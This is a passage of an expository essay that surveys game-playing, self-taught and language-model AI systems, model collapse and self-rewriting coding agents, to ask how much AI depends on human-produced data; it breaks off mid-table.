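A few years later, researchers found that self-taught Go programs had missed something. KataGo, which David Wu developed and released in 2019, learned by self-play in much the same way, but Wu gave it some extra help, including an input that marked stones an opponent could capture in a ladder. It became the strongest publicly available Go program.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo, using about 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's training had used. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet it lost to human amateurs.

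The attacker won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which could take more than an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72 percent of the games.

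One of Wang's colleagues, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer. He won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people used the strategy against several other leading programs.

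KataGo's developers then started some of its practice games from positions where the attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After more training, however, the attacker found a slightly different way to capture the ring and won 47 percent of its games against the repaired version.

KataGo had learned from the positions that arise when it plays itself, and such rings apparently seldom appear in those games. A human player would have avoided the blunder. Wang and colleagues did not show that studying human games would have prevented it, since people seldom build these rings either. But their results are a warning for anyone who plans to rely on re-derived knowledge. A program can be far better than people on average and still miss something an amateur can see, and nobody may notice for years.

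Self-taught programs have also found things that people didn't know. AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by playing against itself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) presents a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero and finding positions that illustrate them. After seeing these positions, four top grandmasters got better at solving problems of the same kind. The sample is small, but the result suggests that at least some of what a machine discovers alone can become part of human culture.

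### StarCraft II without human games

DeepMind's next large project, AlphaStar, tested the value of human data directly. It played StarCraft II, a real-time video game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings, raise armies and try to destroy each other, without either seeing the whole map. AlphaStar chose from about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a game lasted thousands of steps. By October 2019 it ranked above 99.8 percent of officially ranked human players.

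Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three ways AlphaStar used human games. First, it learned to imitate the players in 971,000 recorded games. Second, when it then trained by reinforcement learning against a league of its own past and present versions, it received a penalty if its choices drifted from those of the version trained by imitation. Third, it sometimes earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which a player had produced the first 20 buildings and units.

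To see how much each of these mattered, they trained weaker versions in a simplified setup, with one map, one of the game's three races and limited practice. They rated them on an Elo scale where a player that does nothing scores zero.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
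| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, the "very easy" opponent that comes with the game scored 418. The version without human data was therefore much worse than an opponent designed for complete beginners.

In the middle of the table, reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points, but the penalty for drifting away from human play added another 380. AlphaStar evidently benefited from staying close to human play throughout training, not just from starting there, because otherwise it tended to abandon strategies that were hard to improve in favor of a few easy ones.

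DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains the problem as one of exploration, or finding good things to try. The program had to take thousands of actions before it learned whether it had won. Suppose it had become fairly good with ground troops and then tried aircraft. Until it could construct the right buildings, spend resources on the aircraft and fly them well, it would lose more often than before. Reinforcement learning would therefore push it back to ground troops.

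As a hypothetical example, if a strategy needs 20 correct decisions in a row and a program has a one in ten chance of making each one by luck, it will complete the whole sequence on average once in 10^20 attempts. At a billion attempts per second, that would take about 3,000 years. A recorded human game shows the entire sequence at once, and the program only has to improve it.

Go is easier for an untrained system to learn than StarCraft. Even two random players produce a winner, because the rules can score any finished board, and AlphaGo Zero could search ahead with a perfect simulator to check what a move would lead to. AlphaStar had no such search to help it find the slightly better moves among its bad ones.

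Vinyals and colleagues concluded that human data was critical to AlphaStar's performance. Their 2019 test shows that a method that works very well with human examples can fail almost completely without them. It doesn't prove that StarCraft is impossible to learn without human data, because it covered only one learning method and a limited amount of practice.

### Dota 2 and hand-made rewards

OpenAI Five, a set of programs that played the team video game Dota 2, overcame a similar exploration problem without imitating human players. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 steps for the program. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games against the public.

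OpenAI Five, unlike AlphaStar, did not need human games. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) state in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they trained it by self-play and used data from human games only to vary the items its characters bought during practice.

The program had a lot of human help in other forms. The developers used their own knowledge of Dota 2 to write a list of rewards, which gave the program feedback during each game instead of only at the end. It earned 5 points for winning and 6 for destroying an enemy barracks, and lost a point when one of its characters died. It also earned a little for every piece of gold. Hand-written rules handled some decisions, such as which items to buy, and the program played with only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

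In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues removed the list and rewarded the program only for winning. It learned much more slowly but still reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a simple hand-written bot and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. A program can therefore learn useful play from wins and losses alone, even in a very long game, though this experiment stopped far short of expert level.

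Human knowledge can enter a system through the reward as well as through examples. A few dozen reward values for Dota 2 contain far less information than 971,000 recorded StarCraft games, but choosing them still required a lot of experience playing Dota 2.

### Diplomacy and shared conventions

In the board game Diplomacy, self-taught programs had trouble with coordination rather than skill. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, and nobody can get far without temporary allies. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. One player's army can support another's attack, but only if the order names the exact attack the other player makes. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to guess each other's intentions from their moves.

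Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program, DORA, entirely by self-play. They began with a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. DORA averaged a score of 87 percent over 26 games against top human players, or 78 percent after a correction for luck. But a program trained specifically to exploit DORA could beat it about 90 percent of the time.

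In the full game, DORA and SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, each did badly when surrounded by copies of the other. Seven equally good players would each average about 14.3 percent, but one DORA scored only 11 percent against six copies of SearchBot, and one SearchBot scored 1.1 percent against six copies of DORA.

Bakhtin and colleagues think DORA had settled on conventions very different from those of human players. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone does it, so you can't work out from physics which side people use in Japan. Two copies of DORA trained separately by the same method could not cooperate with each other either. When one copy played with six of the other, it scored between 3 and 8 percent.

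The researchers also used self-play to improve a program that had learned from human games. It scored 36.3 percent against six copies of SearchBot. It shared conventions with its opponents because it had learned from human games, and self-play had made it better at using them.

Conventions don't cause this trouble in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains that sound self-play methods for such games approach a strategy that, if the game is balanced, will not lose on average to any opponent. But conventions matter a great deal once players need to cooperate. A program that taught itself to play a cooperative game involving free conversation would almost certainly invent some language other than English.

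Conventions like these depend on how they happened to develop, so DORA could have learned them only by playing with people or studying their games. To deal with humans, an AI therefore needs to learn some of humanity's heritage, however good it is at working things out for itself. An AI that didn't need human partners would not have this reason to learn it.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulator. DreamerV3, a more recent program from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, learned to make its own simulator. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes how it became the first program to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. The work appeared in the journal *Nature* in 2025.

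Minecraft puts each player in a new, randomly generated world made of blocks. To get a diamond, the player has to work through a chain of 12 items, collecting wood, making tools and using them to mine materials for better tools. This takes an experienced person about 20 minutes.

DreamerV3 had three neural networks. The first, called a world model, learned to predict the outcome and reward of each action. The second estimated how good each predicted situation was, and the third chose actions. The last two learned mostly from short sequences generated by the world model, while the program kept playing the real game to collect new experience and correct the model.

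Every copy of DreamerV3 that Hafner and colleagues trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of nonstop play. Each copy used one graphics processor for nine days. VPT, an earlier system that learned from recordings of paid human players and then practiced, used 720 processors for nine days.

DreamerV3 still had some help. It received rewards for items along the way to the diamond, so it didn't have to complete the whole chain by chance before learning anything. This removed much of the difficulty that had defeated the version of AlphaStar trained without human data. The researchers also used a setting that made blocks easier to break, because a program that is still trying things at random rarely holds a key down long enough to break one.

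The next version went back to human data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which obtained diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training. It built a world model from recordings of people playing and practiced inside it. The recordings covered 2,500 hours of play, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey that now covers Dreamer 4.

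That is about 104 days of play, so Dreamer 4 drew on more experience than DreamerV3 had gathered alone, but all of it came from people playing. The difference hardly matters in a video game, where a program can fail repeatedly without doing any damage. A robot that learns to cook by trial and error might start fires, so its builders would have a strong reason to show it recordings of people cooking first.

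## Language models: how much of their ability is inherited

Language models are the most general AI systems built so far, and all the leading ones began by learning from human writing. This is the strongest evidence that inherited content matters. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it could only play Go. A language model can explain a tax form, translate a poem, repair a program and prove a theorem, and nobody has produced that range of abilities in a system that started without human text.

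That doesn't show that human text is necessary, because the text already existed and was cheap to collect, so companies had little reason to try anything harder. Better evidence comes from experiments that remove some of the human material to see what still works. Researchers have left out the worked solutions, then the problems, and finally some of the text itself.

### The size of the inheritance

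Developers measure training text in tokens, which are fragments of words averaging about three-quarters of a word in English. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest language datasets contain tens of trillions of words and finds that dataset sizes have grown by a factor of 3.7 per year.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives an unusually full account of what goes into a language model. Most models in K2-Horizon, a family of open language models, learned from 22 trillion tokens. Other AI models wrote about 10 trillion of these. The remaining 12 trillion or so came from sources such as web pages, Wikipedia, old books, scientific papers, patents, court opinions and the proceedings of the European Parliament. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 200,000 years to read those 12 trillion tokens.

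Machine-written text has become common in training data only recently. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its 2024 model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company did not deliberately add machine-written text, but some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. For Solar Open, a model that specializes in Korean, machine-written text made up 4.5 trillion of about 19.7 trillion training tokens, and up to 64 percent of the data in the later phases of training, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). Other developers are more selective. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes filtering out machine-written text that adds little information, such as poor translations and the output of weaker models.

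Machine-written text still carries a lot of human heritage. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes generating over 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing material from the web. The K2-Horizon team had a model write 259 million programming tasks, but each prompt included a known algorithm and a piece of real code. The model ended 73 percent of the tasks with "Good luck!", which it presumably learned from people who write programming puzzles, and the team had to delete the phrase.

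### Reasoning without human solutions

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in *Nature* in 2025, is the best-known attempt to teach a language model to reason without showing it how people do it. Its developers trained DeepSeek-V3-Base with reinforcement learning, skipping the stage that usually comes before that, in which a model imitates good answers.

They gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic, and a simple program calculated the reward. Half of the reward depended on whether the final answer was right. The program compared mathematics answers with known ones and ran tests on code. The other half depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers, but the reasoning itself could take any form.

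For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training method then scored each answer against the others:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward for one answer, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. Suppose four answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the other twelve get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the four right ones.

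Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It reached 86.7 percent when the developers sampled several answers and took the most common one. The model also began to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point, it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step.

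The scoring formula shows why the starting model matters. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. It has to get some questions right by itself before practice can help. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that DeepSeek-V3-Base could already do this because its training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including many examples of step-by-step reasoning.

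A network with random weights would almost never produce a correct answer to learn from. If it picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts. Go is different because a game between two terrible players still has a winner to learn from, while two terrible answers to a mathematics problem are usually both wrong.

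R1-Zero would switch between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution, probably because its training text was mostly in those two languages. To make a more usable model, R1, the developers added thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then trained it further on general writing and on what users prefer. The AIME score barely changed, finishing at 79.8 percent. But scores rose from 46.6 to 83.3 percent on a test of following instructions, and from 24.7 to 87.6 percent on a test of how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

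R1-Zero resembles DORA, the self-taught Diplomacy program, in this respect. Practice with a reliable reward made R1-Zero much better at problems with checkable answers, but did less to help it make itself understood, which depends on what other people happen to expect.

### Reasoning without human problems

People still had to collect the questions and answers that R1-Zero practiced on. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which does without these too. It is a single language model that sets itself programming problems and then tries to solve them.

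Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, so that an input of 3 gives an output of 7. The model can practice on this in three ways:

- Deduction: given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given a description and several pairs of inputs and outputs, such as 3 and 7 or 5 and 11, write a program that fits them and also works on pairs it hasn't seen.

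The loop starts when the model looks at some of its earlier problems and proposes a different one. Ordinary software then runs the program twice to check that it works and gives the same result. The run also supplies the correct answer, so no person has to. Next, the model tries to solve the problem and earns a reward if it succeeds.

The model also earns a reward for proposing a good problem. Zhao and colleagues estimate the model's success rate, s, from several attempts. If s is 0 or 1, the problem is impossible or trivial for now, and the reward is zero. Otherwise, the reward is 1 − s, so a problem that the model solves once in eight tries earns 0.875, and one that it solves seven times in eight earns 0.125. This pushes the model toward problems that are hard but within reach, and they get harder as it improves.

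The process began with one example, a program that returns its input. The average score of a model with about seven billion parameters, or weights, rose from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on mathematics tests. This model scored 50.4 overall, beating the best comparable model, which was trained on 57,000 collected problems and scored 48.6. The Absolute Zero Reasoner did better than that model on coding but worse on mathematics.

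The "zero data" in the title refers only to the practice stage. The starting model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 specialized in code, had already been trained on an enormous amount of text. How much a model gains from this practice also seems to depend heavily on what it inherited. The same loop added about 10 points to the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and 13 to a larger version, but only about 3 to Meta's Llama 3.1, which is roughly the size of the smaller Qwen model. Ordinary practice on human-made problems didn't help Llama much either, adding 4.5 points.

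### Does practice add abilities?

Several of the same researchers had already questioned whether this sort of practice teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, and pass@256 comes closer to measuring which problems it can solve at all.

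Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, 1 attempt | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| After training, 1 attempt | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Before training, 256 attempts | almost 100% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| After training, 256 attempts | almost 100% | 0% | 50% |

Training has made this model's success rate on a single attempt more than seven times as high, but the model no longer solves Problem B, even in 256 attempts.

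Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when they had only a few attempts, but the untrained ones overtook them as the number of attempts rose. On the Minerva problem set, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while pass@256 fell.

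A model given hundreds of attempts might reach a right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would have about a 23 percent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the untrained model's rarest successes. For 24 of 25 very hard problems that it solved in a set of grade-school mathematics questions, at least one solution had valid reasoning.

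"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. By contrast, distillation, in which a smaller model studies solutions written by a stronger one, extended the range of problems the smaller model could solve. If this is right, the smaller models inherited abilities that practice alone did not give them.

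Critics reply that the practice was too short or too narrow. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review that calls the debate unresolved, describes researchers who argue that models do find new solutions if they train for long enough on unfamiliar tasks. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers some support for this. Short training mainly taught a model to present its answers in the right format, but longer training also modestly improved its reasoning. Even so, the researchers gave the original model 29 problems that only the trained model had got right, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. These were grade-school problems, so the result may not hold for harder ones.

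Studies of models' internal activity haven't settled whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in reinforcement learning and active by the end, which suggests that training had created something new. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted mistakes in worked solutions and found that a model's internal activity revealed them about equally well throughout training, so they favor the view that training only brings out existing abilities. Yet their model's pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent, whereas Yue and colleagues had seen it fall.

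Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple skills until a model can chain them into solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If practice raises its accuracy to 95 percent per step, it will succeed about 36 percent of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but for practical purposes it has gained the ability to write the proof.

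The dispute matters less to the question of heritage than it may seem, because both camps study models that already learned the simple skills in pretraining. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), it is still unclear how far such models can learn completely new skills. A seed AI that started without human text would have to get the simple skills from somewhere else.

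### Training on text that nobody wrote

One possible source is data from a simple mathematical process. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses grids of cells in which each cell keeps changing according to the state of its neighbors. A small neural network supplies the rule for these changes. Different networks produce different patterns, so to predict the grid's next state, a model has to infer the rule.

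Lee and colleagues trained language models on 164 million tokens of these patterns before giving them ordinary text. The models then learned language up to 1.6 times faster and ended up as much as 6 percent better at it. The patterns worked better as preparation than 1.6 billion tokens of good human text, even though the grids contain no words, facts or opinions. They seem to teach something closer to architecture than to content, such as how to look for a hidden rule.

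A later comparison, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), was less encouraging. It tested three kinds of artificial data, including cellular automata, against spending the same computing power on human text. Human text worked better every time, even when the researchers had only 100 million tokens of it and had to train on them repeatedly. Artificial data could help as an addition when human text was scarce, but the benefit shrank as the amount of human text grew.

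Neither experiment tried to do without human text altogether, and it is hard to see how patterns in a grid could replace it. A model might learn from these patterns to keep track of nested structures or infer a rule from examples, but it could not learn from them that Paris is the capital of France.

*It's All Training* (2026) goes further by introducing SYNTH, a training set made entirely of machine-written text. A model with 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH could answer questions straight away, while the same model trained on web pages produced no valid answers until it had further training. But SYNTH's text is based on 50,000 Wikipedia articles. The projects that pretrain on machine-written text have mostly changed how models inherit human knowledge.

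### Discovery with inherited tools

Recent work in mathematics shows that a system can depend on human heritage and still find things nobody knew. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. As Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out, Olympiad problems have known answers, so this didn't necessarily mean that AI would contribute to research, but it has since contributed a great deal.

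Human researchers also build on what they inherit. One example comes from the study of elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − 2. This one has the solution x = 3, y = 5, and a simple geometric construction turns it into other solutions in fractions or whole numbers. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate an endless supply this way. Most curves that mathematicians meet have a rank of 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether ranks have a maximum.

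In 2006, the mathematician Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve with a rank of at least 28. He searched an infinite family of curves on a single surface, nearly all with a rank of at least 17, for ones with extra solutions. His record stood until 2024, when he and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve on the same surface with 12 extra solutions, for a rank of at least 29 (Simons Collaboration, *Record breaking elliptic curve!*, 2024).

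The new curve was a real discovery that nobody could have made just by reading. But the search relied on a surface that had already produced a record 18 years earlier. An AI that searched the same surface for a curve of still higher rank would be making discoveries with an inherited method.

Computer-checked proofs combine inheritance and discovery in a similar way. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if each step follows from what came before. An AI that writes a proof in Lean usually builds on Mathlib, a library of basic definitions and standard theorems that mathematicians have spent years writing and proving. The AI can cite a theorem about prime numbers in one line instead of proving it again. A system without Mathlib could in principle rebuild the theorems, since they are convergent knowledge, but it would be less likely to choose the same definitions or arrange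 them in the same order.

### Language models as cultural technology

Some social scientists think inheritance is the main thing to understand about language models. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They describe a large model as a new way of "allowing humans to take advantage of information other humans have accumulated", and argue that it is a mistake to see these models mainly as intelligent agents. A later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, calls it a category error to regard them as self-motivated agents in the making.

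This view helps explain why the abilities of the Absolute Zero Reasoner depended so much on its starting model, and why R1-Zero wrote in a mixture of the two languages that made up most of its training data. It also conflicts with Hanson's picture of an AI that owes almost nothing to the past. On this account, a language model without its inheritance would have nothing to write.

The comparison with print no longer holds once a model starts adding to what it received, because the model is then acting within a culture as well as transmitting it. R1-Zero went from solving about one AIME problem in six to nearly four in five by practicing, with no new human solutions to copy. Human mathematicians also get their notation, their methods and most of their problems from other people, and nobody concludes that they only pass on what others have done.

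A model also keeps only a fraction of the text it learned from. At two bytes per parameter, the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model takes up about 64 gigabytes. Its training text, at roughly four bytes per token, takes up about 88 terabytes, nearly 1,400 times as much. Even very good compression would leave the text far too large to fit in the model. If a language model replaced the library it learned from, it would preserve many of the ideas and a few famous passages, but most of the exact wording would be lost.

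## What successive generations of models lose when they drop the past

In some experiments, researchers have a language model write a replacement for the text it learned from, train a second model only on that replacement, and repeat the process. These experiments are probably the closest thing we have to a test of what happens when an AI discards its heritage.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in July 2024, is the best-known study of models trained on earlier models' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that these models get steadily worse over successive generations, which they call model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and usually has much less variety.

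The researchers started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then used the model to generate the next 64 tokens after each 64-token passage, producing an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on that collection, and so on for nine generations. They measured each model's perplexity on real articles, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token, so lower is better. The first model scored 34, and models trained only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse.

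In another version, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original articles, and the damage was minor. These models also made twice as many passes through their training data, so the original articles may not explain all of the difference. Even the version without them discarded only part of the human heritage, because every generation started from a model that had already learned English from human text.

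### Why rare cases go first

The same effect occurs with a bell curve, without any neural network. Suppose the heights of a country's women average 165 centimeters, with a standard deviation of 7. A researcher measures 100 women and keeps only the sample's average and standard deviation, which are the "model". The researcher then uses the model to generate 100 new heights, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process.

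About 1 woman in 370 is more than 21 centimeters taller or shorter than average. A random sample of 100 women has a 76 percent chance of including none of them, so most samples of that size give no direct evidence that such women exist.

The curve also gets narrower. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, comes out slightly too low when you measure it around the sample's own average. For n measurements it is (n − 1)/n of the true value on average, a familiar bias that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, include in their analysis. If every generation replaces the data, the bias compounds:

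average variance after t generations = original variance × ((n − 1)/n)^t

With 100 measurements and 100 generations, this leaves 37 percent of the variance, or a standard deviation of about 4.2 centimeters. If the center of the curve hasn't moved, the share of women more than 7 centimeters from the average falls from 32 percent to 10 percent. The share more than 21 centimeters away falls much more sharply, from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

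Shumailov and colleagues corrected the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, and proved that the spread still eventually shrinks to zero. Random errors compound from one generation to the next, so a fall of 50 percent followed by a rise of 50 percent leaves only 75 percent of the original.

The average drifts as well, by around 0.7 centimeters in the first generation, and nobody can correct it without the original measurements.

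Chance has a similar effect on things that come in distinct kinds. Suppose 2 percent of a library's poems are in an unusual form, and each generation of the library is drawn at random, with repeats, from the one before. A form missing from one generation can't appear in any later one, so eventually every poem will be in the same form. The unusual form has a 2 percent chance of being the one that remains.

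### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tried adding each generation's output to the old training data instead of replacing that data. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. When new stories replaced old ones, the error rose with each generation. By the eighth, one model wrote sentences such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant, twice would measure how much she lovedk." When the researchers kept all the earlier stories, the error stayed level or fell.

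Having more data was only part of the reason. The models still got worse, though more slowly, when an ever larger supply of new stories replaced the old ones.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories, so although this experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, that data didn't come directly from people.

In a test with photographs of faces, models whose training data kept all the old pictures still produced both men and women, but even these models apparently stopped producing glasses and other accessories.

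Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, which fits a straight line, or its equivalent with more variables, to noisy data. Let c be the average squared error of the first model, leaving out the noise that no model could predict. With T data points per generation, d input variables and noise of variance σ², c = σ²d/(T − d − 1). After n generations, the error is:

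- replacing the data: c × n
- accumulating the data: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which always stays below c × π²/6, or about 1.64c

The accumulating formula follows from how much weight the newest data gets. In generation n, the newest batch is only 1/n of the total, so its noise shifts the fitted line by only 1/n as much as it would alone. Squaring the shift gives 1/n². The table shows the error as a multiple of c:

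| Training data for each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only, always the same size | 10 | 100 |
| Newest batch only, but growing in proportion to n | about 2.9 | about 5.2 |
| Everything so far, including the original | about 1.55 | about 1.63 |

After ten generations, replacing the data leaves an error about six and a half times as large as accumulating it does. Accumulation limits the decay but never brings the error below that of the first model, because these models had no new information to improve with.

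### When collapse happens

Researchers have since learned more about when model collapse occurs. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In one case, a face generator's error doubled within five generations and then leveled off. One team called this collapse, while another thought it showed that collapse had been avoidable. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions rest on the false assumption that developers delete all their old data with each generation, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

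A more realistic worry is that developers collect text from the web without knowing which parts a machine wrote. Turgeman and Tirer studied this with bell curves. In their setup, the pool of data keeps growing, and each new batch mixes real samples with samples from the current model. They proved that the model converges on the truth exactly when this sum grows without limit:

(share of the new batch that is real) × (new batch ÷ whole pool), added up over all rounds

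Any fixed share of real data, even 1 percent, is enough to make the squared error in the estimated average disappear over time. The share can also shrink toward zero if it does so very slowly. If no real data arrives after the start, the error never disappears, but it never exceeds twice its starting value.

Even with enough real data, improvement can be very slow. Halving the squared error takes twice as many samples when all the data is real, 32 times as many when 90 percent of each new batch comes from the model, and about 10^15 times as many at 99 percent. In practice, a small share of real data mixed into generated data would be almost useless unless someone could tell them apart.

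Other results are less encouraging. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. The proof assumes the synthetic data's quality stays fixed, whereas the samples in Turgeman and Tirer's setup improve as the model does, so the two results are compatible. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard assumptions, but also constructs artificial cases in which models collapse arbitrarily fast even with accumulation.

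*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. That is true of a chain of models trained only on earlier models' output, but anyone who has kept the original data can train a new model on it.

Some communities would lose more than others. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that collapse threatens communities with little text online, whose languages are rare in the data. It also considers the view that some loss could be useful, because false or biased information might disappear too. But rarity is a poor guide to what is false, so a chain of models could lose a correct account of a minor battle while preserving a popular myth about a major one.

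### Checking against something outside

A model can learn from its own output if something reliable checks it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own pictures. Without checks, the digits degenerated badly. When an outside verifier rejected the poor ones, the final digits looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 images in the dataset.

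The verifier, which could be a person or a better model, supplies information that the generator lacks. Yi and colleagues show mathematically that the retrained model eventually converges on whatever the verifier treats as true. If the verifier is biased, the early improvement stalls and may reverse.

AlphaGo Zero had an ideal verifier in the rules of Go. A seed AI with laboratories and telescopes could similarly check many of its beliefs against the world. In the heights example, it could measure another 100 women. Model collapse is therefore weak evidence that such an AI would need human material to stay accurate about physics or chemistry.

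But if the heights were those of women who lived in 1700, measuring people today wouldn't replace the lost records, which are path-dependent.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

Some self-improving systems deliberately keep their own past. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system of the same name that rewrites a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead tries the change and measures the result.

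The system starts with one agent and an archive. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, and a language model analyzes that agent's failures and suggests an improvement. The agent then edits a copy of its own code, and the system runs the new version on a set of programming tests. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Only about half of the new agents could still do so.

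The system prefers agents that score well and have few successful offspring. It gives each agent a weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working offspring)

An agent that solves 50 percent of the tasks and already has nine working offspring gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves only 20 percent but has no offspring gets almost the same weight, 0.047, so weak agents can still be selected.

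Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, and Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
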